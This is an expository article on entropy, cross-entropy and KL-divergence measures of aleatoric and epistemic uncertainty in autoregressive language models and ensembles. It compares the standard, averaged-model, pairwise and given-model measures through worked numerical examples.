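# Cross-entropy measures of uncertainty for autoregressive language models and how they are estimated by sampling

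## Entropy, cross-entropy and uncertainty about the model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible pieces of text and generates text by sampling according to those probabilities. If it is asked the same question several times, its answers may differ. Uncertainty researchers try to quantify this variation so that a person or program can decide which answers to rely on. Several of the measures they use are cross-entropies. A cross-entropy measures how improbable, on average, text sampled from one probability distribution is under another.

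The dataset of *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) includes the request "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". A model might answer "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half, and it would be right every time. If asked which faction won the battle of Naseby, the same model may again split its answers evenly if it never learned that only "Parliamentarians" is correct. The outputs look the same in both cases, but they vary in the first because two answers are acceptable and in the second because the model does not know the answer. A web search would help with the question about Naseby, but not with the first request, where the model's answers are already correct.

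### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model gives a sequence its probability as a product of next-token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. For a prompt x and an answer y of three tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

A text of L tokens has L such factors. Machine translation and speech recognition systems commonly have this form too, so *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) could treat both with one set of measures. The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If every token in a 50-token text has probability 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 0.005, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

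The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability: zero for a certain outcome, and larger the less probable the outcome is. Entropy, a measure that goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, is the average surprise when the outcomes come from the distribution itself:

H(p) = − Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that splits its probability evenly between Royalists and Parliamentarians has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats.

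Cross-entropy keeps the average over p but takes the surprise from a second distribution, q:

CE(p; q) = − Σ p(y) log q(y)

Let p be the even split and q the distribution with 0.9 and 0.1. Half of the draws from p are Royalists, with a surprise of 0.105 under q, and half are Parliamentarians, with a surprise of 2.303. The average is 1.204 nats. That exceeds the entropy of p by 0.511 nats, and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, for which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kullback–Leibler information*, cites a 1951 paper by Kullback and Leibler:

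KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The relation between the three quantities holds for any pair of distributions. Under q the surprise of an outcome equals its surprise under p plus log [p(y) / q(y)]; averaging both sides over p gives

CE(p; q) = H(p) + KL(p || q)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It also depends on the order of its arguments. When outcomes are drawn from q, the surprise under the even split p is always 0.693 nats. Subtracting the entropy of q, 0.325 nats, gives a divergence from q to p of 0.368 nats, compared with 0.511 nats from p to q. If q assigns probability zero to an outcome that has positive probability under p, the cross-entropy and the divergence from p to q are both infinite.

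The same identity applies to the training loss of a language model, which is the cross-entropy from the true distribution of text to the model's predictions. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits this loss into the entropy of the text, which no model can remove, and a KL term that a better model would reduce. Nobody can observe the split directly, but the paper estimates the entropy of recent web text at about 0.317 nats per byte, within a range from 0.260 to 0.334. Measures of a model's uncertainty instead apply the identity to text generated by the predicting model itself, with the second distribution standing in for the unknown true model.

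### Not knowing the right model

Training picks one setting of a network's parameters, although many others would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian approach uses all of them, starting from a prior, which is a probability distribution over parameter settings before any data is seen. The training data D turns the prior into a posterior, which gives more weight to the settings that explain the data better. The averaged prediction, also called the posterior predictive or the Bayesian model average, is the average of the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior.

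Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so researchers work with a handful of models and treat them as samples from it. Such a set is an ensemble, and the averaged prediction becomes a plain mean over its M members:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, wₘ)

where wₘ stands for the parameters of member m.

Dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network, provides an ensemble with relatively little computation. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed how to interpret dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. One leaves dropout on at prediction time and runs the network repeatedly, so that each random pattern of missing units acts as another model. Training several networks takes more computation. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation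 using Deep Ensembles*, trained each network on the full dataset from a different random start, with the data in a different order, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They recommended five networks as a default. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse; such a resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not regard their ensemble as a posterior. They noted that Bayesian averaging assumes one model in the class is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and may do better when none of them is true. Malinin and Gales still take the Bayesian view because it gives the resulting measures a clear interpretation, but there is no guarantee that five training runs represent the posterior well.

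Training even five large language models from scratch costs more than most budgets allow. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) mentions studies that instead use low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network fixed. But in experiments, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models disagreed less when they had shared more of their training before branching off. The researchers infer that ensembles built around one trained network miss much of the variety that separate training runs would show.

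### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The total uncertainty in a prediction has an aleatoric part, which comes from randomness in the output, and an epistemic part, which comes from not knowing the right model. Malinin and Gales call these data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where the uncertainty is purely aleatoric because no extra context or training data would allow a better forecast than 50 per cent heads.

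An ensemble of two models shows how one might separate uncertainty about the model from the rest of the uncertainty. Both models give each answer a probability of 0.5 when asked to name a faction. When asked about Naseby, one model gives the Royalists 0.9 and the other gives them 0.1. The averaged prediction is an even split for both questions, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model's own entropy is also 0.693 nats for the first question, but only 0.325 nats for the second. The gap of 0.368 nats on the Naseby question reflects the models' disagreement and equals the KL divergence from either model to the averaged prediction.

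Disagreement can reveal only part of what the models do not know. If both members had given the Royalists a probability of 0.9, they would have agreed and both been wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call such shared error the invisible part of epistemic uncertainty, and they measured how it changes with model size. For the open DataDecide models trained on the C4 web corpus, their fitted curves imply that making the models ten times larger reduces disagreement by about 31 per cent and shared error by about 42 per cent. Total epistemic uncertainty therefore falls as models grow, and disagreement between ensemble members reveals a larger share of what remains.

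Authors use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" differently. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has narrowed its candidates down to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it means the number of models remaining. They find a similar dispute over model classes that are too simple for the data. Some authors call the leftover error aleatoric because no amount of data removes it, while others call it epistemic because a richer class would. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) departs further from common usage, labelling a confident wrong answer epistemic and a hesitant wrong answer aleatoric.

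The single model that splits evenly over Naseby is a harder case, since there is no second model to disagree with it. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) would call its uncertainty epistemic, because the flat distribution comes from missing knowledge. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of whichever model makes the prediction, so the same 0.693 nats would be aleatoric. One can compute this quantity without access to the truth, but "aleatoric" then no longer means "harmless", because a high value may reflect either several good answers or ignorance. Authors also define total uncertainty differently, some as the entropy of the averaged prediction and others as one of several cross-entropies.

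### Sampling texts and scoring them

The sums so far had two terms, but a sum over all sequences of length L has K to the power L terms when the vocabulary has K tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the example size in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), allows just over a billion two-token sequences and about 10 to the power 90 twenty-token sequences. Computing the entropy exactly would require the probability of every sequence, and Malinin and Gales point out that each probability takes a run of the model.

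A Monte Carlo estimate of entropy replaces the full sum over texts with the mean surprise of texts sampled from the model. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. For the distribution with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, whose entropy is 0.325 nats, 100 draws give a standard error of 0.066, and reducing that error to a tenth takes 10,000 draws. Carnegie Mellon University's handout *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024) stresses that this rate does not depend on the number of dimensions, whereas the computation needed for conventional numerical integration typically grows exponentially with that number. This makes sampling practical for text, but the error can still be large because it also depends on how much the surprise varies from draw to draw,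 which can be a great deal for long texts.

The samples must come from the distribution that the average is taken over. CE(p; q) is an average over p, so p generates the texts and q is used only to assign them probabilities.

Generating a text takes one pass through the network per token, since each new token depends on the ones before it. Scoring a text, which means computing the probability a model assigns to it, takes a single pass because all the tokens are already there. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) relies on this to get the log-probability of every token in a complete sequence from one pass. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, illustrate the difference with a short answer about gravity that takes five passes to generate and one to score. When they replaced free-text benchmarks with versions in which models only scored ready-made answers,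 evaluation time fell more than 35-fold on average. Scoring an existing text with a second or third model therefore takes little computation, provided one has access to the model's probabilities.

### Judging an uncertainty score

Since nobody knows the true uncertainty of an answer, researchers usually test an uncertainty score by how well it performs a task, such as distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. For example, if two wrong answers score 1.2 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, then the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means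 that every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. The same calculation works for any two groups, such as familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not show that a measure has the right size in nats. Which measure performs best also depends on how they are evaluated. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, on the ICLR Blogposts site, reports that Mucsányi and colleagues found different estimators to be best for detecting wrong outputs, measured by AUROC, and for deciding when to abstain.

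*Why Don't You Know?* tests such rankings when answers can vary either because the model is uncertain or because several answers are correct. Its dataset contains 539 questions with one correct answer each and a matching version of every question that accepts any of several. The main metric, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how much a score's ranking of answers improves on a random ranking, relative to a perfect one. Averaged over five language models, sampling estimates of a single model's entropy scored 0.587 on the one-answer questions and 0.425 on the others. All 16 methods compared did worse on the second set. When several answers are correct, a model that has learned them spreads its probability among them, which raises its entropy just as guessing would.

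## Cross-entropy as a measure of total uncertainty

The competing definitions of total uncertainty have a common root. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer and colleagues showed that one can read all of them as approximations of a single quantity, the cross-entropy from the distribution that makes the prediction to the true one:

CE(p; p*) = H(p) + KL(p || p*)

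The predicting model has distribution p, and the true model, which generated the training data, has distribution p*. The total uncertainty is the average surprise that the predicting model's outputs would cause an observer who knew the true probabilities. Its aleatoric part is the entropy of p. Its epistemic part is the divergence from p to p*, which measures the extra surprise that comes from predicting with the wrong model. If p and p* are the same, the total is the entropy of p*.

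The model that splits its answers evenly between Royalists and Parliamentarians has an entropy of 0.693 nats. If the request is to name either faction, the true distribution might also be an even split, in which case the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats and the epistemic part is zero. For the question about Naseby, the true distribution might instead give 0.99 to Parliamentarians and 0.01 to Royalists, to allow for slips. Half of the model's answers then have a surprise of 0.010 nats and the other half 4.605, so the total uncertainty rises to 2.308 nats, of which 1.614 are epistemic. Cross-entropy distinguishes these two cases, while the model's own entropy is the same in both, but computing cross-entropy requires the true distribution.

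Cross-entropy depends on the order of its arguments. CE(p*; p) is the average surprise of real outcomes under the model, which is also the model's expected loss. In the example, this total is 0.693 nats for both questions, because every answer has the same surprise under an even split. All of it is aleatoric for the faction request, whereas the Naseby question has 0.056 nats of aleatoric and 0.637 nats of epistemic uncertainty. Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues (2025), in *From risk to uncertainty*, built a related framework on this expected loss, known as pointwise risk. Schweighofer and colleagues prefer to put the predicting model first. They argue that the aleatoric part should describe the model actually in use, because nobody can predict with the unknown true model.

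### Which model predicts, and what replaces the truth

To compute this cross-entropy, one has to choose which model makes the prediction and what to substitute for the true distribution. Schweighofer and colleagues consider three options for each choice, which gives nine measures.

The predicting model can be a single fixed model, such as a downloaded network, the averaged prediction of an ensemble, or a new model drawn from the posterior for each prediction. Hardly any systems use the last option, but its aleatoric part, the expected entropy of models drawn from the posterior, is useful. For a given posterior, it is the best approximation to the entropy of the true model, although it may be too high or too low.

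A single reference model can also replace the true distribution. This is usually a crude approximation, but it suits speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text and a large model, which serves as the reference, checks it. Another option is the averaged prediction, which often works well for neural networks even though no single plausible model may have those probabilities. One can also compare the prediction with every model and weight each comparison by the model's posterior probability, since any of the models could be the true one.

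The aleatoric part depends only on which model predicts. The total is the same whether the ensemble predicts with its average or with a freshly drawn member, so the nine cells contain only six different totals. In the cell where the averaged prediction fills both roles, its divergence from itself is zero, so its entire entropy counts as aleatoric.

### Four forms and their origins

Let p₁, …, p_M be the distributions that the M members of an ensemble predict, and let p̄ be their mean. The formulas below hold for a single next token and for a whole text.

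In the standard measure, a freshly drawn member predicts and the averaged prediction replaces the truth:

(1/M) Σₘ CE(pₘ; p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + MI

MI = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ || p̄)

The left-hand side equals the entropy of the averaged prediction, p̄. The surprise of an outcome y is −log p̄(y) for every member, and the members' probabilities for y average to p̄(y), so the sum becomes −Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y). Schweighofer and colleagues trace this measure to a 2011 paper on active learning by Houlsby and colleagues. Its epistemic part is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, which is how much we would expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which model is right. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects that this quantity measures conflict between models more than ignorance.

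The averaged-model measure exchanges the two roles. The averaged prediction produces the output, and each member in turn replaces the truth:

(1/M) Σₘ CE(p̄; pₘ) = H(p̄) + RMI

RMI = (1/M) Σₘ KL(p̄ || pₘ)

Malinin and Gales introduced reverse mutual information because they could estimate it from text that an ensemble already generates. They measured total uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction, not by the cross-entropy, which appears in their appendix only as an unnamed term from which they subtract an entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues later included the cross-entropy in the grid and credited it to Malinin and Gales.

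RMI is the lautum information between the choice of model and the outcome. Palomar and Verdú defined lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards) by exchanging the arguments of the KL divergence in the definition of mutual information. Like mutual information, it is zero only when the two variables are independent (*Umlaut information*, 2025). For an ensemble, independence means that all members make the same prediction.

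The given-model measure applies when someone has already chosen a model. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an epidemic. Forecasters have chosen one infection rate from early data, but other rates would also explain those data. If models with the other rates give similar forecasts for a certain date, the chosen model's forecast for that date deserves trust. If their forecasts differ from it, the chosen model's forecast is uncertain, however confident that model is.

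To derive the measure, Schweighofer and colleagues began with the entropy of the chosen model plus its divergence from the unknown true model. They then imagined that the true model comes to light later, as if someone had drawn it from the posterior, and took the expected divergence over such draws. With g for the given model, which need not belong to the ensemble, the result is

(1/M) Σₘ CE(p_g; pₘ) = H(p_g) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(p_g || pₘ)

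A candidate model contributes much to the divergence only if it fits the training data well and disagrees with the given model about the input. Ordinary ensemble training optimizes only for fit, so it can miss such candidates and underestimate the epistemic part. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore searched, for each input, for "adversarial models", which explain the training data about as well as the given model but predict something different. To estimate the expected divergence, they sampled models around the ones they had found and reweighted the samples to correct for the deliberate search.

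The pairwise measure averages the given-model measure over all possible choices of the given model:

(1/M²) Σₘ Σₙ CE(pₘ; pₙ) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + EPKL

EPKL = (1/M²) Σₘ Σₙ KL(pₘ || pₙ)

In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) proposed cross-entropy as a replacement for the standard measure of total uncertainty, which in their view wrongly treats the averaged prediction as the truth. Malinin had already discussed the epistemic part, the expected pairwise KL divergence, in his 2019 doctoral thesis as a measure of how much the members of an ensemble differ.

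### One total with two splits

The averaged-model and pairwise measures have the same total. The reason is that cross-entropy is linear in its first argument. For any distribution q,

CE(p̄; q) = −Σ p̄(y) log q(y) = (1/M) Σₘ CE(pₘ; q)

because p̄(y) is the mean of the members' probabilities for y. If q is each member in turn, averaging over those choices gives the averaged-model total on the left and the pairwise total on the right.

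The same equation leads to the relation between the three epistemic parts. Splitting each cross-entropy into an entropy and a divergence gives

H(p̄) + KL(p̄ || q) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ || q)

The entropy of the averaged prediction exceeds the mean entropy of the members by exactly MI, as the standard measure shows. Moving the members' entropies to the left-hand side therefore leaves

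MI + KL(p̄ || q) = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ || q)

This holds for every q, including a reference model from outside the ensemble. Now let q again be each member in turn and take the average. KL(p̄ || q) becomes RMI, the right-hand side becomes EPKL, and so

EPKL = MI + RMI

The shared total is the sum of the expected entropy of the members, MI and RMI. The averaged-model measure counts the first two terms as aleatoric and only RMI as epistemic, while the pairwise measure counts both MI and RMI as epistemic. The standard measure omits RMI, so its total is never larger than the shared total.

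Malinin and Gales wrote that only MI separates "cleanly" into total and data uncertainty. This is correct if the total must be the entropy of the averaged prediction. MI is a difference between two entropies, whereas Palomar and Verdú showed that their reversed form of MI is not generally a combination of entropies. But if the total can be a cross-entropy, RMI and EPKL are also each a total minus an aleatoric part. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore call Malinin and Gales's conclusion an error.

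These identities assume that the predicting models and the models that stand in for the true model come from the same posterior. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that, in practice, people often choose models for averaging by their accuracy on held-out data, but want the possible true models to be as varied as the data allows. Many of the identities fail when the two sets of models differ. For example, the standard total becomes a cross-entropy between two different averages instead of an entropy.

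### One token and two members

Suppose an ensemble has two members and only two tokens can come next. One member gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5. The averaged prediction is 0.7 and 0.3.

The members' entropies are 0.325 and 0.693 nats, with a mean of 0.509. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.611, so MI is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102. The KL divergences from the two members to the averaged prediction are 0.116 and 0.087, and their mean is also 0.102.

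RMI uses the divergences in the other direction, from the averaged prediction to each member. The divergence is 0.154 nats to the confident member and 0.082 nats to the undecided one, so the RMI is their average, 0.118 nats. Adding this to the entropy of the averaged prediction gives a total of 0.729 nats.

The pairwise measure averages over four ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. When the confident member predicts, the cross-entropy is 0.325 to itself and 0.693 to the undecided member. When the undecided member predicts, it is 1.204 to the confident member and 0.693 to itself. The mean is again 0.729. Subtracting the members' expected entropy of 0.509 leaves an EPKL of 0.220, the sum of 0.102 and 0.118.

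| Measure | Total (nats) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| Averaged-model | 0.729 | 0.611 | 0.118 |
| Pairwise | 0.729 | 0.509 | 0.220 |
| Given-model, confident member | 0.509 | 0.325 | 0.184 |
| Given-model, undecided member | 0.949 | 0.693 | 0.255 |

The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding. The two given-model totals average to the pairwise total of 0.729. The confident member has the lower total, mainly because its own entropy is low, so a user who had chosen that model would see less uncertainty than the ensemble implies. The largest and smallest epistemic parts in the table differ by a factor of 2.5, although all five rows describe the same two predictions. A value in nats therefore means little unless the measure is named.

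RMI is larger than MI in this example, but not always. If there are only two possible tokens, and three members give one of them probability 0.1 while a fourth gives it 0.5, MI is 0.083 and RMI is 0.081. The two differ because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Schweighofer and colleagues also derived a version of the grid for the Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities. In that version, the counterparts of MI and RMI are equal, and the pairwise term is twice as large as each.

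### What limits each measure

MI cannot exceed log M, where M is the number of members. The averaged prediction p̄ gives each member a weight of 1/M, so its probability for any outcome y is at least 1/M times any one member's probability. The ratio pₘ(y) / p̄(y) is therefore at most M, and MI, which is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, is at most log M. This limit is 0.693 nats for two members, 1.609 for five and 2.303 for ten.

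The upper limit on MI does not depend on the number of outcomes. With five members, the MI of a whole text is at most 1.609 nats whether the text has ten tokens or a thousand, provided that p̄ is the mean of the members' probabilities for whole texts. MI reaches the limit when no two members assign probability to the same outcome, and further differences between their predictions do not change it.

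RMI and EPKL have no such limit. To see why, keep the undecided member of the example and let the other member give the second token a smaller and smaller probability:

| Probability of the second token under the confident member | MI | RMI | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.118 | 0.220 |
| 0.001 | 0.212 | 0.649 | 0.862 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.216 | 1.511 | 1.727 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.216 | 3.238 | 3.454 |

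MI levels off at 0.216 nats, while RMI and EPKL keep growing. The difference comes from which distribution produces the outcomes. In MI, the confident member's probability for the second token counts only when the outcome is drawn from that member, and such a draw almost never gives the second token. In RMI, outcomes are drawn from the averaged prediction, which gives the second token about a quarter of the time because of the undecided member. Each time it does, the surprise under the confident member is very large. Each further thousandfold reduction in the confident member's probability for the second token adds about 0.86 nats to RMI.

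If one member is certain of the first token and the other is certain of the second, MI reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats, and RMI and EPKL are both infinite. Schweighofer and colleagues describe such a case, in which a machine has a button that lights up either red every time or green every time. Nobody has pressed it yet, and a single press would remove all of the uncertainty. They regard an infinite value as correct, because someone who had bet on the model that always predicts green would be infinitely surprised by a red light.

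Language models usually don't produce exact infinities, because their output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. But very small probabilities are common, and infinities can return if texts are scored with distributions truncated by a sampling method that sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. A single member's extreme prediction contributes less to RMI in a large ensemble, because its divergence has a weight of 1/M, but that contribution has no upper limit at any ensemble size. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, only two of the grid's nine cells guarantee that both the epistemic part and the total are finite: the standard measure and the cell in which the averaged prediction fills both roles.

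### Averaging over pairs of models

The definition of EPKL uses two independently drawn models, and there are two ways to average over pairs. In the two-member example, the divergence is 0.368 nats from the confident member to the undecided one and 0.511 nats in the other direction, for a sum of 0.879. Dividing this sum by M² = 4 gives 0.220, while dividing it by M(M − 1) = 2 gives 0.439.

Dividing by M squared treats the ensemble as the complete set of possible models. Two independent draws from that set select the same member with probability 1/M, and a member's divergence from itself is zero, so the average should include these zeros. The identity EPKL = MI + RMI holds only when dividing by M squared, because MI and RMI also use the mean over these M members. In the example, only the value from this division, 0.220, equals 0.102 plus 0.118.

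Dividing by M(M − 1) leaves out the pairs that match a member with itself. This makes sense if the members are a small sample from a much larger posterior, in which two independent draws would almost never be the same model. The estimate of the posterior's EPKL is then unbiased, whereas dividing by M² gives an estimate that is on average (M − 1)/M times the true value. The correction applies only to EPKL, so MI and RMI computed from the same members in the usual way no longer add up to the corrected EPKL.

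The appendix of Schweighofer and colleagues proves the identity and then gives estimation formulas that divide the pairwise sums by N(N − 1), with N for the number of models. For the ten networks in their experiments, the EPKL from this formula is about 11 per cent larger than the sum of the other two estimates. Their formula for the total cross-entropy has a further problem. It runs over all pairs, including each model with itself, and a model's cross-entropy to itself is its entropy, not zero. Applied literally to the example, the formula adds four cross-entropies and divides by two, which gives 1.458 nats, twice the correct 0.729. Leaving out the self-pairs gives 0.949 nats, which is the expected entropy of 0.509 plus the corrected EPKL of 0.439. (That it equals the given-model total for the undecided member is a coincidence.)

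For a fixed number of models, the choice of divisor multiplies every EPKL score by the same constant, so it cannot change an AUROC computed from those scores. However, it can change which of two inputs has the higher total uncertainty, because excluding the self-pairs multiplies the weight of the disagreement between members by M/(M − 1) relative to their entropy. The effect is greatest for small ensembles, with the weight doubling for two models and rising by a quarter for five.

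## Arguments and tests on which version to use

The identities between these measures hold whichever one a researcher prefers. The choice depends on how well each score works in practice and on what the aleatoric and epistemic parts should mean, which researchers dispute. Many of the tests use image classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of classes, so one can compute every measure exactly for a given ensemble without sampling outputs.

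### The averaged prediction as a stand-in for the truth

In the 2023 paper that proposed the pairwise measure, Schweighofer and colleagues objected that the standard measure treats the averaged prediction as the truth. Under the posterior, any of the plausible models could be the true one, but their average may match none of them. In the example of the machine whose button always lights up the same colour, one model gives red a probability of 1 and the other gives green a probability of 1. Their average gives each colour a probability of 1/2, which is wrong under both models.

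In their later paper on the grid, Schweighofer and colleagues grant that the averaged prediction is often a good approximation for neural networks and that it keeps an ensemble's epistemic part finite. Another argument for using it is that it is the single reference closest to the members. The identities imply that the mean divergence from the members to any reference distribution q is MI plus the divergence from the averaged prediction to q, so MI is the smallest epistemic value that any single reference can give. If the truth is one of the members, the expected divergence is EPKL, which exceeds MI by RMI.

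### Which distribution comes first

The objection also depends on the order of the arguments in the cross-entropy. Kotelevskii and colleagues put the true distribution first, and so does *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024). Both groups start from proper scoring rules, which are losses that are lowest on average when a forecaster reports the true probabilities. The surprise of the actual outcome is one such loss.

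*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) presents an earlier version of the first framework, which splits the expected loss at an input into two parts. The Bayes risk is the expected loss when predicting with the true distribution, and the excess risk is the rest. If the loss is the surprise, the Bayes risk is the entropy of the true distribution, and the excess risk is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the prediction. Kotelevskii and Panov regard the Bayes risk as the aleatoric part because it does not depend on the model.

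Nobody knows the true distribution, so this approach also needs ensemble members or their average to replace it. It leads to the same three epistemic parts, but with the roles exchanged:

| Epistemic part | Predicting model first | True distribution first |
|---|---|---|
| MI | A member predicts; the average replaces the truth | The average predicts; a member replaces the truth |
| RMI | The average predicts; a member replaces the truth | A member predicts; the average replaces the truth |
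| EPKL | A member predicts; another draw replaces the truth | A member predicts; another draw replaces the truth |

When the true distribution comes first, the standard measure matches the usual way of using an ensemble, in which the average is used as the prediction and any member might be right. The standard measure then doesn't assume that the average is the true distribution, but RMI does. Schweighofer and colleagues criticize this assumption, and only EPKL avoids it in both orders.

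For these three measures, changing the order affects the interpretation but not the numbers. When a user has chosen one fixed model, it changes the numbers too. In the earlier example, the confident member assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other member assigns an even split. If the user has chosen the confident member, the total with the predicting model first is 0.509 nats, of which 0.325 are aleatoric. With the true distribution first, the total is 0.765 nats. The aleatoric part is then 0.509 nats because it is now the expected entropy of the possible true models.

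Kotelevskii and Panov acknowledge that some inputs have no meaningful true distribution. If a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of a pigeon, there is no good way to define the true probabilities of "cat" and "dog". They also found no general rule for choosing among the approximations of the excess risk, because the best one depends on whether the estimated total is too high or too low for a given input, which nobody knows in advance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the true distribution first and derives a family of measures from it, one for each loss function.

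### What a clean split means

Before comparing the measures, Malinin and Gales defined total uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction and data uncertainty as the expected entropy of the members. A measure splits cleanly in their sense if it equals total uncertainty minus data uncertainty, and only MI does. EPKL also subtracts data uncertainty, but from a different total. RMI subtracts what they call total uncertainty instead of data uncertainty.

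Schweighofer and colleagues take a cross-entropy as the total, so for them it also splits cleanly into EPKL and an aleatoric part. In 2023, however, they agreed with Malinin and Gales about RMI. They wrote out the split and noted that the other part, the entropy of the averaged prediction, was not exclusively aleatoric. Their later grid counts that entropy as aleatoric whenever the averaged prediction produces the output. The algebra is the same in all three papers, so the disagreement is about the definitions.

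The definition affects how a user should read a score. For the question about Naseby, two models gave the Royalists probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged-model measure assigns 0.693 nats to the aleatoric part and 0.511 to the epistemic part (RMI). The aleatoric figure correctly describes how much the ensemble's answers will vary, but 0.368 nats of it come from disagreement between the models, which a web search would remove. The pairwise measure counts those 0.368 nats as epistemic and gives 0.879. Someone who wants to know how much uncertainty further information could remove should therefore not rely on RMI alone.

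### Requirements for measuring ignorance

A more basic criticism appears in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues doubt that expected entropy and MI are suitable measures at all, and they list properties that any good set of measures should have:

- All three quantities are never negative, and the epistemic part is zero if the posterior puts all its weight on one prediction.
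- The total and the epistemic part reach their maximum when the posterior is uniform over all possible predictions.
- Spreading the posterior out around the same mean increases the total and the epistemic part, or at least does not reduce them.
- Moving the posterior closer to an even prediction, with its shape unchanged, increases the total and the aleatoric part, or at least does not reduce them.
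- Moving the posterior without changing its spread leaves the epistemic part unchanged.

Wimmer and colleagues test the standard measure on events with two outcomes. A prediction is then a single number, the probability of the first outcome, and the posterior is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. A uniform posterior, which commonly represents complete ignorance, has a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats, of which 0.5 are aleatoric and 0.193 epistemic. If the posterior instead puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1, the outcome is certain but it is not known which one it is. The total is again 0.693 nats, but all of it is epistemic. Wimmer and colleagues think the uniform posterior should have the higher epistemic uncertainty, since a learner who has ruled out everything between 0 and 1 knows more than one who has ruled out nothing.

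Schweighofer and colleagues reject the requirement behind this example. They reply that a uniform posterior represents the greatest uncertainty about the parameter, whereas predictive uncertainty concerns the output. Predictive uncertainty, they argue, depends on how much the possible models' predictions differ, not on how many models are possible. Their own measure, EPKL, departs even further from the requirement, since it is 0.5 nats for the uniform posterior and infinite for the other one.

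The pairwise measure does better when the posterior spreads out. The standard total depends only on the posterior mean, so it is 0.693 nats both for a learner who is sure the coin is fair and for one who knows nothing about it. The pairwise total is 0.693 nats for the first learner and 1 nat for the second.

The paper reports an MI of 0.04 bits for a posterior that is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 bits for one with the same spread that is uniform between 0.45 and 0.85. The formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so MI does change with the posterior's location, but much less than reported. RMI and EPKL also change with location, because a given difference between two probabilities gives a larger KL divergence when they are close to 0 or 1.

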